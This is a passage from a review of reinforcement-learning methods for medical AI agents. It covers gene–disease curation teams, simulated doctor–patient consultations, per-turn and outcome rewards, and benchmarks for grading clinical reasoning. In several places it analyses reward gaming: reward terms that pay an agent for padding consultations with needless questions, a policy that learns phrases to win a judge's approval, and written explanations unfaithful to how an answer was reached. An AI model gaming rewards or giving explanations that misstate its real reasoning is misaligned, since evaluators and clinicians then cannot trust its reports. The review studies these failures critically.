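The process labels are imperfect too, because they can omit valid evidence. ClinGen asks its curators for the most pertinent evidence needed to settle a class, not a complete review of the literature, and advises them to put genetic evidence first. Once the animal and rescue experiments have reached their limit of 4 points, another mouse study adds nothing to the score, so a curator may well leave it out. If a sub-agent finds that study, the finding counts as an error, and in training the supervisor loses reward for calling the sub-agent. The F1 scores therefore understate how much real evidence the team finds. Clinicians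 could estimate the gap by checking a sample of the findings marked as errors against the articles.

### One agent or a team?

With the mixed reward, the single agent had more correct verdicts and a higher evidence F1 than the team at all three model sizes. It gave 7 more correct verdicts at 1.7B, 12 more at 4B and 17 more at 8B. The team was ahead only on exact evidence at 8B, by one case. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the single agent scored higher overall.

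The comparison is not entirely fair to the team. The single agent's process reward scores the evidence subtypes directly, while the supervisor's covers only the choice of agents, and the sub-agents that name the subtypes are not trained. At test time, the supervisor also receives mistaken replies of a kind that was absent from its training. This could explain why the larger teams gave worse verdicts than the smallest one, if a larger supervisor relies more on the replies and so makes more errors when they are unreliable. This is only a guess, but Lee and colleagues could test it by giving the trained supervisors correct annotations on the test cases and seeing whether their ranking changes.

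The study presents the OCRL case as an example of what the team does better. The single agent found the zebrafish model but missed the rescue, and the study suggests that specialised sub-agents help when the abstract does not state the evidence clearly. The published reasoning does not really support this. The single agent wrote that the OCRL paper "also mentions rescue experiments", then wrote in its next paragraph that the abstract did not mention them. The supervisor noticed the rescue experiments in the same abstract before calling any sub-agent. The single agent's mistake was to contradict itself, and it is hard to tell from one case whether a team would usually avoid that.

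The paper's main argument for the team is that people can audit it. Each sub-agent leaves a separate report with an article, a subtype and an explanation, much like the summaries that curators write, whereas the single agent gives one long chain of reasoning and a bare list of subtypes. Separate reports should be especially useful when new studies appear. ClinGen's procedure requires panels to re-evaluate a Moderate classification two years after its last approval and a Limited one after three. If a new rescue experiment had been published by then, a curator could read the old rescue report, add the experiment and leave the other five reports alone.

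This is a reasonable argument, but Lee and colleagues measured how well the systems predict classes and evidence, not whether the reports help curators. A developer could also ask the single agent to explain every item on its list, which would give curators much of the same benefit with less computation. Reports must also be correct to be useful, and even with the mixed reward, the 4B team's set of evidence was exactly correct in fewer than a third of cases. A curator would therefore have to check most of it against the articles.

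In the OCRL case, a curator auditing the team's output would find two accurate reports followed by a conclusion that ClinGen's points do not support, and could keep the reports and discard the conclusion. In a better system, the agents might propose points for each piece of evidence, including the genetic evidence, and a program could add them up, as ClinGen's software already does for its curators, so the supervisor would not have to supply the conclusion. The process reward could then compare the proposed points with the curators' scores, and a curator could trace a wrong verdict to the score that caused it.

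## Training agents to question patients and order tests

The supervisor in the gene–disease system had one turn to request evidence. A doctor can ask many questions, and each answer may change what to ask next. The steps of a consultation are therefore questions, tests and the decision to stop.

A single reward at the end of a consultation trains an agent poorly in which questions to ask and which tests to order. Suppose the breathless man tells an agent only that he is short of breath. The agent asks about recent operations, his legs, his pulse, his diet, his pets and his sleep, and then diagnoses pulmonary embolism. As with the steps of written reasoning, an outcome reward gives every question the same positive advantage, whether or not it helped. If the agent had diagnosed pneumonia instead, all six questions would have received the same negative advantage.

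A written exam case mentions the swollen calf whether or not the policy uses it, but in a consultation the agent learns of it only by asking. If none of the eight rollouts asks, GRPO cannot compare rollouts with and without the question to estimate its value. Training can also reward stopping early. An agent that asks one question and names the most common cause of breathlessness will be right about many patients, and wrong mainly about those with rarer and perhaps more dangerous conditions.

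A reward for each turn can show the agent which questions helped. The danger is that it also pays the agent just for asking.

### A point for every answered question

*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards its agent in exactly this way. DoctorAgent-RL has a doctor, a patient and an evaluator. The doctor is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The patient, a second copy of that model, answers from a hidden medical profile, and the evaluator calculates the reward. Only the doctor learns, so this is the simpler kind of multi-agent training, in which the patient is part of the environment.

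The cases come from three collections of real Chinese consultations, which DeepSeek-V3 helped to clean and translated into English. There are 8,086 for training and 2,082 for testing. The doctor first imitated 1,000 dialogues with added reasoning and then trained with GRPO. The reward for a consultation is

$$R = 5\,(F1_{\text{diagnosis}} + F1_{\text{advice}}) + R_{\text{information}} + R_{\text{protocol}}$$

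The F1 scores measure how many words the doctor's diagnosis and advice share with the recorded ones. This is a crude test because a wrong diagnosis can outscore a correct one. If the recorded diagnosis is "pulmonary embolism", "pulmonary oedema" scores 0.5 because one of its two words matches, while "blood clot in the lung", which means the same as the recorded diagnosis, scores 0. The information term adds 1 for each question the patient answers and subtracts 2 for each one the patient refuses. The protocol term subtracts 2 for a badly formatted question and 5 if the doctor gives no diagnosis within the turn limit.

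Suppose the doctor has ten turns with the breathless man and must use the last for the diagnosis. The table compares three consultations, each with an F1 of 0.6 for advice.

| Consultation | Answered questions | Diagnosis and advice | Question points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four useful questions, then embolism | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| The same four and five needless ones, then embolism | 9 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
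| Nine questions, then pneumonia | 9 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The efficient consultation receives the same reward as the one that reached the wrong diagnosis. If GRPO compared only these three consultations, those two would each get an advantage of −0.71 and the padded one would get +1.41.

The turn limit reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. During training, each consultation has a random limit of 2 to 10 turns, and the doctor sees how many remain. With a limit of five, the doctor has time for only the four useful questions before diagnosing. But under any limit, each answered question earns another point, and the reward subtracts nothing for the patient's time. The penalty of 5 pushes the doctor to diagnose by the last turn but gives it no reason to do so sooner.

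The reward weights don't prevent needless questions either, since five of them add as much reward as a perfect diagnosis. With the penalty for refusals, asking a question lowers the expected reward only if the patient would refuse to answer more than a third of the time. The penalty therefore doesn't deter needless questions that a patient can easily answer, such as one about an old allergy.

Reinforcement learning does not seem to have made the doctor agent ask more and more questions. It took fewer turns than the version trained only to imitate dialogues, which scored 6.5% lower, but still more than many of its competitors. Feng and colleagues regard all of these turns as valuable, but some may be unnecessary, since none of their ablations removes the question reward.

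A 32-billion-parameter model graded the diagnoses and advice on the test cases. DoctorAgent-RL averaged 53.9 out of 100, ahead of every other model compared. Skipping the imitation stage lowered the score by 5.5% and produced the shortest consultations. Training with a fixed turn limit lowered it by only 1.2%, but that version kept its consultations to the length used in training even when the prompt specified a different one. Blinded human evaluators compared the models on 100 simulated cases and ranked DoctorAgent-RL first for diagnosis, question quality and coverage of relevant information.

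### Judging what the doctor says

*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the doctor model for the quality of each turn. Three copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, act as the doctor, the patient and the judge. The judge scores each turn from −5 to 5 on eight qualities: safety, reasoning, medical accuracy, information gathering, completeness, agreement with a reference, empathy and humility. The turn's reward is the weighted average of these scores, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The final diagnosis earns a separate reward of 1 if right, 0.5 if partly right and 0 if wrong.

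A veto stops high scores on other criteria from offsetting a serious mistake. A negative score for safety sets the reward to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75. Suppose the doctor kindly tells the breathless man that his raised D-dimer proves he has a clot, and the judge gives −1 for accuracy and 4 for everything else. The weighted average would give a reward of +0.64, but the veto sets it to −0.75.

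This works like MedAgent-R1's gate but applies to each turn. It also requires the judge to detect the false claim, and in the MedPRMBench results, the two prompted medical models of this size missed most errors.

Before it replies, the doctor agent also sees two relevant examples from a store of earlier turns that earned high rewards. Two physicians rated the retrieved examples as helpful in 83.87% of cases, which would match 26 of 31 examples, and harmful in none.

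Lai and colleagues trained a version without the per-turn reward, one of the few direct tests of that reward's effect. HealthBench grades answers to health conversations against written criteria, and MAQuE uses simulated patients.

| Measure | Before training | Without per-turn reward | Full Doctor-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, overall | 25.1 | 32.6 | 36.3 |
| MAQuE, accuracy | 49.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
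| MAQuE, coverage of relevant information | 33.5 | 36.1 | 38.5 |
| MAQuE, empathy | 43.2 | 63.2 | 93.8 |

The per-turn reward raised empathy by 31 points but coverage by only 2, so it seems to have changed how the doctor talks much more than what it finds out. The 8-point gain in accuracy is more encouraging, but it may amount to just eight cases, because every accuracy score in the paper's MAQuE results is a whole number, as it would be with 100 cases.

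Two physicians rated Doctor-R1's clinical skills as comparable to those of GPT-5 and a specialised model four times its size. The released code is a better guide for repeating the training than the paper's GRPO equation, which contains reward scores but not the policy's probabilities and so could not be used to train a policy.

The two projects also report different HealthBench scores for DoctorAgent-RL. Feng and colleagues report 22.3, while Lai and colleagues measured 15.8 on 500 English cases. Both used GPT-4.1 as the grader. Differences in prompts or choice of cases could explain the 6.5-point gap, but it is larger than the 3.7 points that Doctor-R1 gained from its per-turn reward. Small differences between scores from separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one design is better.

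### Scoring the complete encounter

A developer can also score many parts of the process at the end. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) did this at a much larger scale, training Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on a pool of 57,000 generated cases. Each encounter allowed up to 60 messages and eight tool calls. Besides talking to the patient, the agent submitted a diagnosis, an urgency rating, a management plan and a clinical note.

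Some of the simulated patients are deliberately difficult. In one case, a 33-year-old woman has had swollen lips since the night before. She started lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause such swelling, two weeks earlier. The simulator must call it "a blood pressure pill" unless the agent asks for its exact name or class. In the published rollout, the agent asks for the name, recognises the cause and sends her to emergency care. In cases like this, even an outcome reward encourages the agent to ask the decisive question, because an agent that doesn't ask can only guess. Careful case design can therefore partly substitute for a process reward.

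When the encounter ends, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores it. Management counts for three ninths of the main reward, diagnosis for two ninths, and history-taking, communication, documentation and conversational style for one ninth each. The main reward runs from 0 to 3, so a perfect history adds only 0.33. This cap discourages unnecessary questions better than DoctorAgent-RL's turn limit does. An encounter that runs too long loses between 0.1 and 1 point, and repeated questions lower the style score. A serious safety failure can subtract up to 3 points, enough to cancel the entire main reward.

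With adversarial patients, the trained agent's diagnostic accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 81.0% for the untrained model, and it missed 31% fewer red flags (warning signs of a dangerous illness). Clinicians compared the two on 97 cases without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of cases overall and in 90.7% for how completely it gathered information. This is strong evidence that the training as a whole improved the encounters, as judged by people who had no part in the reward. The comparison with an untrained model does not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the process rather than the diagnosis.

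ResidencyRL also gives one reward for the whole encounter, so the question about the pill shares credit with every other question. SALUS, which Gao and colleagues (2026) built to order diagnostic tests, might avoid this problem. Liévin and colleagues describe it as applying GRPO to each step and dividing the work among agents with separate roles, which could let it credit a scan separately from an unnecessary blood test. Its environment uses 8,600 cases from health records, and an episode can last about 25 turns. Liévin and colleagues give no results, so their brief description is not evidence that the design works.

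### Preferring one next step to another

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model without using another model to score its steps. The model starts from a vague complaint and repeatedly decides which question to resolve next. It answers medical knowledge questions itself and asks a physician to carry out examinations and tests. It first learned this format from about 10,000 worked examples written with help from GPT-4o and o1-preview.

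In the last stage of training, the model proposes several next steps from the same point in a case. A step gets a higher reward if it leads to a correct final answer and, among steps that lead to equally correct answers, if it needs less work from physicians. Training then makes the model favour the steps with higher rewards. Because everything before the proposed steps is the same, comparing them isolates the effect of one decision much better than comparing whole consultations does. Ranking correctness ahead of workload also avoids having to set a numerical trade-off between the two.

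The method still scores a step by the final answer, so it has the same fault as continuation labels. Suppose the model can either ask a physician to examine the man's legs or ask itself what a raised D-dimer means, and it answers its own question with the false rule that a raised D-dimer proves a clot. Both routes lead to a diagnosis of embolism, but the second gets a higher reward because it doesn't need a physician. In easy cases, this preference for less work could teach the model to replace an examination with its own assumptions.

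Xu and colleagues tested the model on 26,018 cases from four public datasets and report higher accuracy than much larger models, with less work for physicians. For these tests, GPT-4o rewrote the precise case descriptions as vague complaints, then played the physician and supplied findings from the case record. In a separate test on 160 real hospital cases, specialists judged that the model's diagnoses could replace their own in 60% to 75% of cases in many departments. Those percentages are imprecise because the nine departments averaged only about 18 cases each.

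### When a dense reward helps

Exact simulators offer a cleaner way to compare the two kinds of reward, without a language model as patient or judge. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built three. One covers requests to refill a prescription, one the assessment of sudden chest or abdominal pain, and one the dose of an anticoagulant. Each case has a hidden level of risk and between 6 and 18 findings that are simply present or absent. The agent asks about one finding at a time and then chooses an action. Its outcome reward is

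$$R = U - 0.03\,n$$

where $U$ is the value of the chosen action for that patient and $n$ is the number of questions. Emergency treatment in a real emergency, after four questions, earns 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83.

Because the program contains every probability and value, it can calculate the best possible sequence of questions. Murphy and Saenz call this policy the oracle. In the acute-pain task, the oracle asks 3.9 questions on average and scores 0.161 more than the best single action for all patients, so asking questions can raise the score.

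Their dense reward adds credit for reducing uncertainty about the hidden risk:

$$R_{\text{train}} = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the possible risk levels after question $t$. It is highest when all levels are equally likely and zero when one level is certain. If a finding raises the chance of an emergency from 50% to 80%, entropy falls by 0.19. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the credit is 0.039, slightly more than the 0.03 penalty for asking a question. A repeated question earns no credit but still incurs the penalty. The entropy reductions add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so the agent cannot earn more credit by splitting its inquiry into many small questions.

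The reward is less "dense" than its name suggests, because training adds all the credit to the rollout's total and GRPO applies that one result to every question. The experiment therefore tests whether rewarding information helps, but not whether it helps to credit each turn separately.

The formula can also penalise the discovery of an emergency. If a finding raises the chance of an emergency from 10% to 40%, the agent has learned something vital, but entropy rises by 0.35 and the agent loses 0.07 in reward. It recovers the loss only if it asks enough further questions to become nearly certain. An agent that stops after the first alarming answer therefore earns less reward than one that asked an irrelevant question. This may partly explain why agents with the information reward asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions in high-risk cases.

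Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they tested each version on 60 new cases per task with the original reward. They also tried training the model to gather information and to make the final decision in separate phases. The table shows the results for acute pain. The fourth column, calculated from the published averages, adds back the reward deducted for questions, so it reflects only the quality of the decisions. The last column gives the share of moderate-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle's reward.

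| Training | Questions | Average reward | Before question costs | Moderate cases solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.33 | 26% |
| Outcome reward | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.34 | 38% |
| With information reward | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.38 | 67% |
| Separate phases, best checkpoint | 4.4 | 0.329 | 0.46 | 63% |
| Separate phases, final checkpoint | 5.0 | 0.304 | 0.45 | 74% |

With the outcome reward, most of the gain came from asking fewer questions. The information reward also improved the decisions, but added about a quarter of a question per case. These two rows average three training runs, and the gap of 0.028 between their rewards is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The gain in moderate-risk cases is more convincing. Separate phases gave the best decisions, but that result comes from one run, the agent asked more questions than the oracle, and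 the developers used the test cases to pick the best checkpoint.

This comparison provides very little evidence about emergencies, because only two of the 60 cases were high-risk. The untrained model could solve one of the two high-risk cases. It kept that ability in all three runs with the information reward but lost it in one of the three runs with the outcome reward.

Murphy and Saenz conclude that a verifiable outcome is not enough to train a reliable agent. That is fair as a practical conclusion, but the outcome reward did not cause the problem in this task. The oracle earns the highest possible average from the same reward while asking more than twice as many questions as the trained agent. The agent asked too few questions because training failed to find the better policy, so a different starting model or more varied rollouts might also help.

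The information reward did not help everywhere. In the dosing task, the oracle asked 3.0 questions on the test cases, and the effect of the reward depended heavily on its weight:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Questions | Average reward | Before question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.76 | −0.022 | 0.061 |
| 0 (outcome only) | 1.40 | −0.012 | 0.030 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 | 0.044 |
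| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 | 0.032 |

Murphy and Saenz prefer a weight of 0.1 because it brings the number of questions close to the oracle's. But the agent trained with this weight asked about as many questions as the untrained model and made slightly worse decisions. Compared with outcome-only training, its extra questions improved the decisions by 0.014 but incurred a penalty of 0.038. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but matching the oracle's number of questions clearly doesn't ensure that the agent asks the right ones. Entropy may be a poor guide because a question can reduce uncertainty about a patient's risk without changing the best dose. Murphy and Saenz suggest that future work reward questions for the chance that their answers will change the decision, which seems more promising.

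In the prescription task, the agent first learned to imitate careful examples, but reinforcement learning with either reward then undid much of that care. The average number of questions fell from 2.8 to 1.3 with the outcome reward and to 1.6 with the information reward. The average over all cases rose from 0.318 to 0.431 and 0.415, respectively, but the average in high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032 and 0.043, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have released a more dangerous agent.

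Reinforcement learning also failed to repair a gap in the training examples. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the imitation stage of the acute-pain task, then tested the resulting agent on a larger set of 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. The agent solved every high-risk case at least once in 12 attempts, but it usually did badly. Training with the information reward raised its average score on these 14 cases from −0.285 to 0.092, but the share it could solve at least once fell from 100% to 14%. It had learned to avoid the worst mistakes without learning the right procedure. Adding the missing examples would probably be a better first step.

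These simulators are precise because they leave out much of what makes a consultation difficult. Patients never misunderstand a question, records never conflict, and a finding is never borderline. The developers chose the value of each action without validation by clinical experts. They also designed the acute-pain task so that an emergency decision needs several findings, which favours methods that ask more. Outside a simulator, nobody has the exact probabilities needed to calculate the information reward, so a developer would have to estimate them, and an agent could learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

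### What a simulated patient can establish

Simulated patients let a developer compare two rewards on the same cases thousands of times, without risk to anyone. They also make some omissions easy to count. For example, if an agent can learn that a patient takes lisinopril only by asking for the name of the pill, a program can record how often it asks. Such tests can show that one agent gathers information better than another under the simulator's rules.

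They cannot show that real patients follow those rules, and an agent may learn the simulator's quirks along with good medicine. The patients in ResidencyRL answer only the first question when the agent asks several at once. For DoctorAgent-RL, a model added symptoms that fit the recorded diagnosis to the patients' profiles, which probably makes them more typical than real patients. Feng and colleagues checked whether their simulated patient volunteered too much or left out important details, but this measures how well it follows its instructions rather than how closely it resembles a person. The breathless man, if he were real, might say that his legs are fine because he assumes a swollen calf is normal after a hip operation. A simulated patient will make that mistake only if its instructions or the underlying model produce it.

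Evidence from real patients is limited. Feng and colleagues recruited 20 people, from their twenties to their eighties, who consulted DoctorAgent-RL online about their own conditions. The agent's diagnosis exactly matched the reference for 14 of the 20 people (70%). With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The conditions covered 15 common types of disease, so the test provides little evidence about rare or urgent ones.

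This result shows that the agent can complete a consultation with real people and often name the right illness. Feng and colleagues write that it bridges the gap between simulation and reality. But they report no results for another model or a doctor questioning the same patients, so it is unclear from this test whether reinforcement learning helped. The 70% also cannot be compared with the score of 53.9 on simulated patients, which measures something else.

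Liévin and colleagues cite promising results with real patients for AMIE, an earlier Google system. AMIE learned from simulated consultations by supervised fine-tuning, so those results support training in simulation more than they support any of the rewards described here. ResidencyRL's developers acknowledge that it still needs a prospective test with patients.

A trial could randomly assign patients to agents trained with and without a process reward, and have a clinician examine each patient and record what the agent failed to ask. It would need far more than 20 patients to provide useful evidence about safety. Even if an agent missed no emergencies in 20 consultations, the true rate of missed emergencies could be as high as 14%.

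## Measuring reasoning separately from answer accuracy

Developers have to measure a model's reasoning directly to know whether a process reward improved it, because accuracy can stay almost the same while the reasoning changes a great deal. The figures below are invented. They compare two versions of a model, called arms, that differ only in the reward used to train them.

| Invented results | Arm A (outcome reward) | Arm B (outcome and process rewards) |
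|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 75% | 74% |
| Share of right answers with sound reasoning | 40% | 60% |
| Cases both right and soundly reasoned | 30% | 44% |
| Cases right but unsoundly reasoned | 45% | 30% |

Arm B scores one point lower on accuracy, but a doctor reading its answers will find far fewer correct diagnoses backed by bad reasoning. A developer would need about 30,000 cases per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the accuracy gap but, if the grading is accurate, only about 175 per arm to detect the 14-point gap in cases that are both correct and soundly reasoned.

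### Designing the comparison

The arms should share a base model, training cases, algorithm and decoding settings. Pan and colleagues warn that all of these affect the result along with the reward, so a gain over some other published model is weak evidence about the reward. Compute is harder to match, because a judge that scores every step adds compute to each update. A fair test could match total compute by giving the outcome-only arm extra rollouts. Both arms should have the same limit on output length, since longer answers are more likely to include what a grader is looking for. Repeating each arm's training two or three times would show how much the results vary by chance.

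The judge that grades the results should not have been used in training, including to label training data. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. Among correct answers, it would rate 48% of arm A's arguments and 62% of arm B's as sound, so it would understate the real gap but still detect it. Now suppose that training did not improve arm B's reasoning, but taught it phrases that make the judge accept half of its unsound arguments. The judge would then rate 66% of arm B's arguments as sound, so a reward that did not improve reasoning would score higher than one that did.

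A judge may also favour a policy from its own model family. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six frontier models write exam questions and judge one another's. The estimated preference for questions from a judge's own family ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points, but none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for this bias is therefore weak, but using a judge from another family takes little extra effort.

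Clinicians should grade a sample from both arms without knowing which arm produced which answer. Grading 100 correct answers from each arm gives them about an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 40% and 60%. At 15 to 20 minutes per answer, this takes one clinician 50 to 67 hours. The clinicians should agree on what a good answer must contain before they see any. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), raters first decide whether the question is reasonable to ask given what was known about the patient at that time. They then mark each grading criterion as suitable or unsuitable and add any missing criteria before grading a response.

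The test should include specialties that were absent from training, as Lee and colleagues did when they split the ClinGen records by expert panel. A policy trained on cardiology cases can learn how a good answer usually reads without learning to weigh evidence, and neurology cases are more likely to reveal this than more cardiology cases. The developer should report results for seen and unseen specialties separately, because an average could hide a drop in the unseen ones.

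### Efficiency, factuality and completeness

Developers do not have to invent their own measures of written reasoning. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, introduced MedR-Bench, which has 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases drawn from published case reports. GPT-4o acts as the judge and splits the assessment of reasoning into three scores:

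$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{\text{steps that add something}}{\text{all steps}}$$

$$\text{Factuality} = \frac{\text{correct steps among those that add something}}{\text{steps that add something}}$$

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\text{reference steps found in the answer}}{\text{all reference steps}}$$

To score factuality, the judge searches the web for each step and compares the step with the top three pages. The reference steps used to score completeness come from the discussion section of the case report.

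Suppose a policy generates five steps about the breathless man: (1) his D-dimer is raised, (2) this proves a clot, (3) his swollen calf suggests a leg clot, (4) the blood test is conclusive, and (5) a leg clot can travel to the lung. Step 1 only restates the case and step 4 only repeats step 2, so efficiency is 3/5, or 60%. Of the other three steps, step 2 is false, so factuality is 2/3, or 67%. If the case report has four reference steps and the answer contains two of them, completeness is 50%.

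Efficiency should be used carefully as a training target because restating a finding lowers the score, and clinicians often need to see the finding to check whether the conclusion is grounded in the case. Factuality has a different limitation, because a web page can show that swollen calves suggest clots but not whether a particular patient has a clot.

Qiu and colleagues tested five reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, and all five diagnosed more than 80% of cases correctly when given all the test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 98.2% for factuality and 83.3% for completeness, so it rarely stated anything false but left out about one reference step in six. QwQ, a wordier model, scored 84.0% for factuality and 71.2% for efficiency, but its completeness was nearly as high as Gemini's, at 80.0%. In treatment planning, most models scored above 95% for factuality, but the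 best of them matched the reference treatment in only 30.7% of cases. Factually correct reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a good treatment decision, although some of the plans that differed from the reference may have been reasonable.

Human reviewers checked 100 cases for each of the judge's three tasks and found it 98% accurate on efficiency, 99% on factuality and 90% on completeness. The factuality figure is limited evidence that the judge can catch errors. If about 95% of the sampled steps were true, a judge that accepted every step would have been 95% accurate, and the sample would have contained only about five false steps.

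### What a judge gains from expert reasoning

MedThink-Bench, described in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tests how much a judge depends on having expert reasoning for comparison. It contains 500 difficult questions from ten areas of medicine. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning for each question step by step, and a third settled disagreements. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads a model's whole explanation and decides whether it supports each expert step, one at a time. The score is the share of expert steps supported.

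| Grader | Range of scores for 12 models | Correlation with experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.453–0.759 | – |
| Judge with expert steps | 0.482–0.769 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Judge without expert steps | 0.823–0.907 | 0.01–0.27 |

Without the expert steps, the judge gave every model a high score and barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones. With them, it came close to the experts and took 52 minutes instead of about 62 hours. Scores still varied by judge even with the expert steps. Most of the larger models scored one set of explanations at about 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models scored the same set between 0.70 and 0.89. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might do better without the expert steps, so including them may not help newer models as much.

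MedGemma-27B had the benchmark's best reasoning score, although it answered only 38.4% of questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered 69.2% correctly but scored lower for reasoning. Across models, the correlation between accuracy and the experts' reasoning scores averaged 0.44. Part of this mismatch comes from correct answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with partly sound reasoning. The scoring probably contributes too, because, like MedCEG's reward, it measures coverage and ignores false additions. In one case, the judge gave credit for reasoning that the model had considered and then rejected.

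A score for how well a model's reasoning covers expert steps needs a separate check for false or irrelevant additions. MedR-Bench uses a factuality score for this, and *CLExEval* (2026) scores whether an answer covers the key findings without obscuring them with distracting detail.

### Two rubrics that still need testing

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, first published in September 2026, would let clinicians grade many kinds of case on one scale. It scores seven areas from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, use of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. The reasoning process has separate scores for validity, coherence, efficiency and completeness. Unlike scoring against a single reference graph, the rubric gives credit for different reasoning if it is clinically sound. A separate flag marks dangerous errors, so high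 scores in other areas cannot hide them.

Nobody has yet tested whether two clinicians using the rubric would agree. They might disagree about the D-dimer claim, for example. One clinician could give the argument 3 for validity because the claim is questionable but does not change the correct diagnosis. Another could give it 1 because a doctor who believed the claim might start treatment without a scan. Both scores fit the published descriptions. The rubric's developers advise anyone who changes the scoring rules after seeing some answers to regrade those answers and then measure agreement on new ones.

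*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a study with stricter controls and has no results yet. Its instrument, REACT-AI, has 13 parts, each with descriptions of performance at each level. Six commercial models will answer five urgent-care cases, with and without extended thinking, three times each. Human raters and language-model judges will score all 180 answers, and no judge will score answers from its own model family. If the judges agree closely enough with the humans, the judges alone will score 3,600 answers to another 100 cases. Agha and colleagues expect results in winter 2027.

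Their test for the judges is worth copying. It requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75, which both measure agreement between scores. An ordinary correlation would not be enough, because a judge that scores every answer one point higher than the humans do can still correlate perfectly with them. The kappa threshold may be hard to reach, since human raters using the simpler instrument that REACT-AI is based on reached only 0.56.

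### Scores for frontier models

Most of the training studies used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It matters whether much stronger models still have reasoning flaws that a process reward could correct, but answer accuracy is becoming a poor way to find out. Prem and colleagues tested six frontier models from late 2025 on 300 new exam questions. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, and their scores did not differ significantly. A test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

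The 2026 process scores are hard to interpret. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) gave three frontier models five tasks written by clinicians, with marking criteria weighted by clinical importance. The models' average scores on the five tasks were 0.38, 0.57, 0.53, 0.48 and 0.09 out of 1. The scores are low partly because the study kept a task only if the models' average was below 0.60. They show that experts can still find cases that frontier models handle badly, but not how common such cases are. The criteria also cover style and following instructions, so the scores measure more than reasoning.

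*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and scored each stage separately. The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests, and generally better at naming the final diagnosis and managing the patient. The study did not grade the arguments behind the answers, so these results do not establish that the models reached correct diagnoses through unsound reasoning. The final diagnosis may have been easier because more information was available by then.

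Reasoning is also hard to grade when models hide it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) graded the full thinking traces of 17 models on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning, but had to leave out models that did not produce such traces. For those models, an outside evaluator can grade only the explanation that comes with the answer. REACT-AI should provide comparable scores for commercial models, but it fixed its list of models in June 2026, and versions such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 will be old by the time it reports.

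### Why good written reasoning can be unfaithful

All of these instruments score only the text a model writes. A model may answer "pulmonary embolism" because the case resembles thousands of exam questions in its training data, then write a textbook explanation. A clinician would rightly give that explanation full marks for soundness, even though it played no part in the answer. The usual process reward has the same limit because its judge also reads only the text, so training can improve the explanation without changing whatever produces the answer.

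Suppose a language model's explanation gives the raised D-dimer as the reason for its diagnosis of embolism. To check this, an evaluator could write four versions of the case and compare the language model's answers with those expected from two simple models.

| D-dimer | Calf, pulse and operation | A model that relies on D-dimer | A model that relies on the other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Present | Embolism | Embolism |
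| Normal | Present | Something else | Embolism |
| Raised | Absent | Embolism | Something else |
| Normal | Absent | Something else | Something else |

When a model diagnoses embolism and cites a raised D-dimer, the original case alone cannot show whether that was its real reason. If the model still answers embolism when the D-dimer is normal, but not when the other findings are absent, its stated reason was not the real one. If its answer changes with the D-dimer, the explanation was faithful, although medically wrong.

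The evaluator also needs harmless edits, such as rewording, and repeated runs of the original case, because answers sometimes change by chance. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that even a consistent change in the answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful, since the edited fact may have affected the answer in a way the explanation does not describe.

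### What the medical tests found

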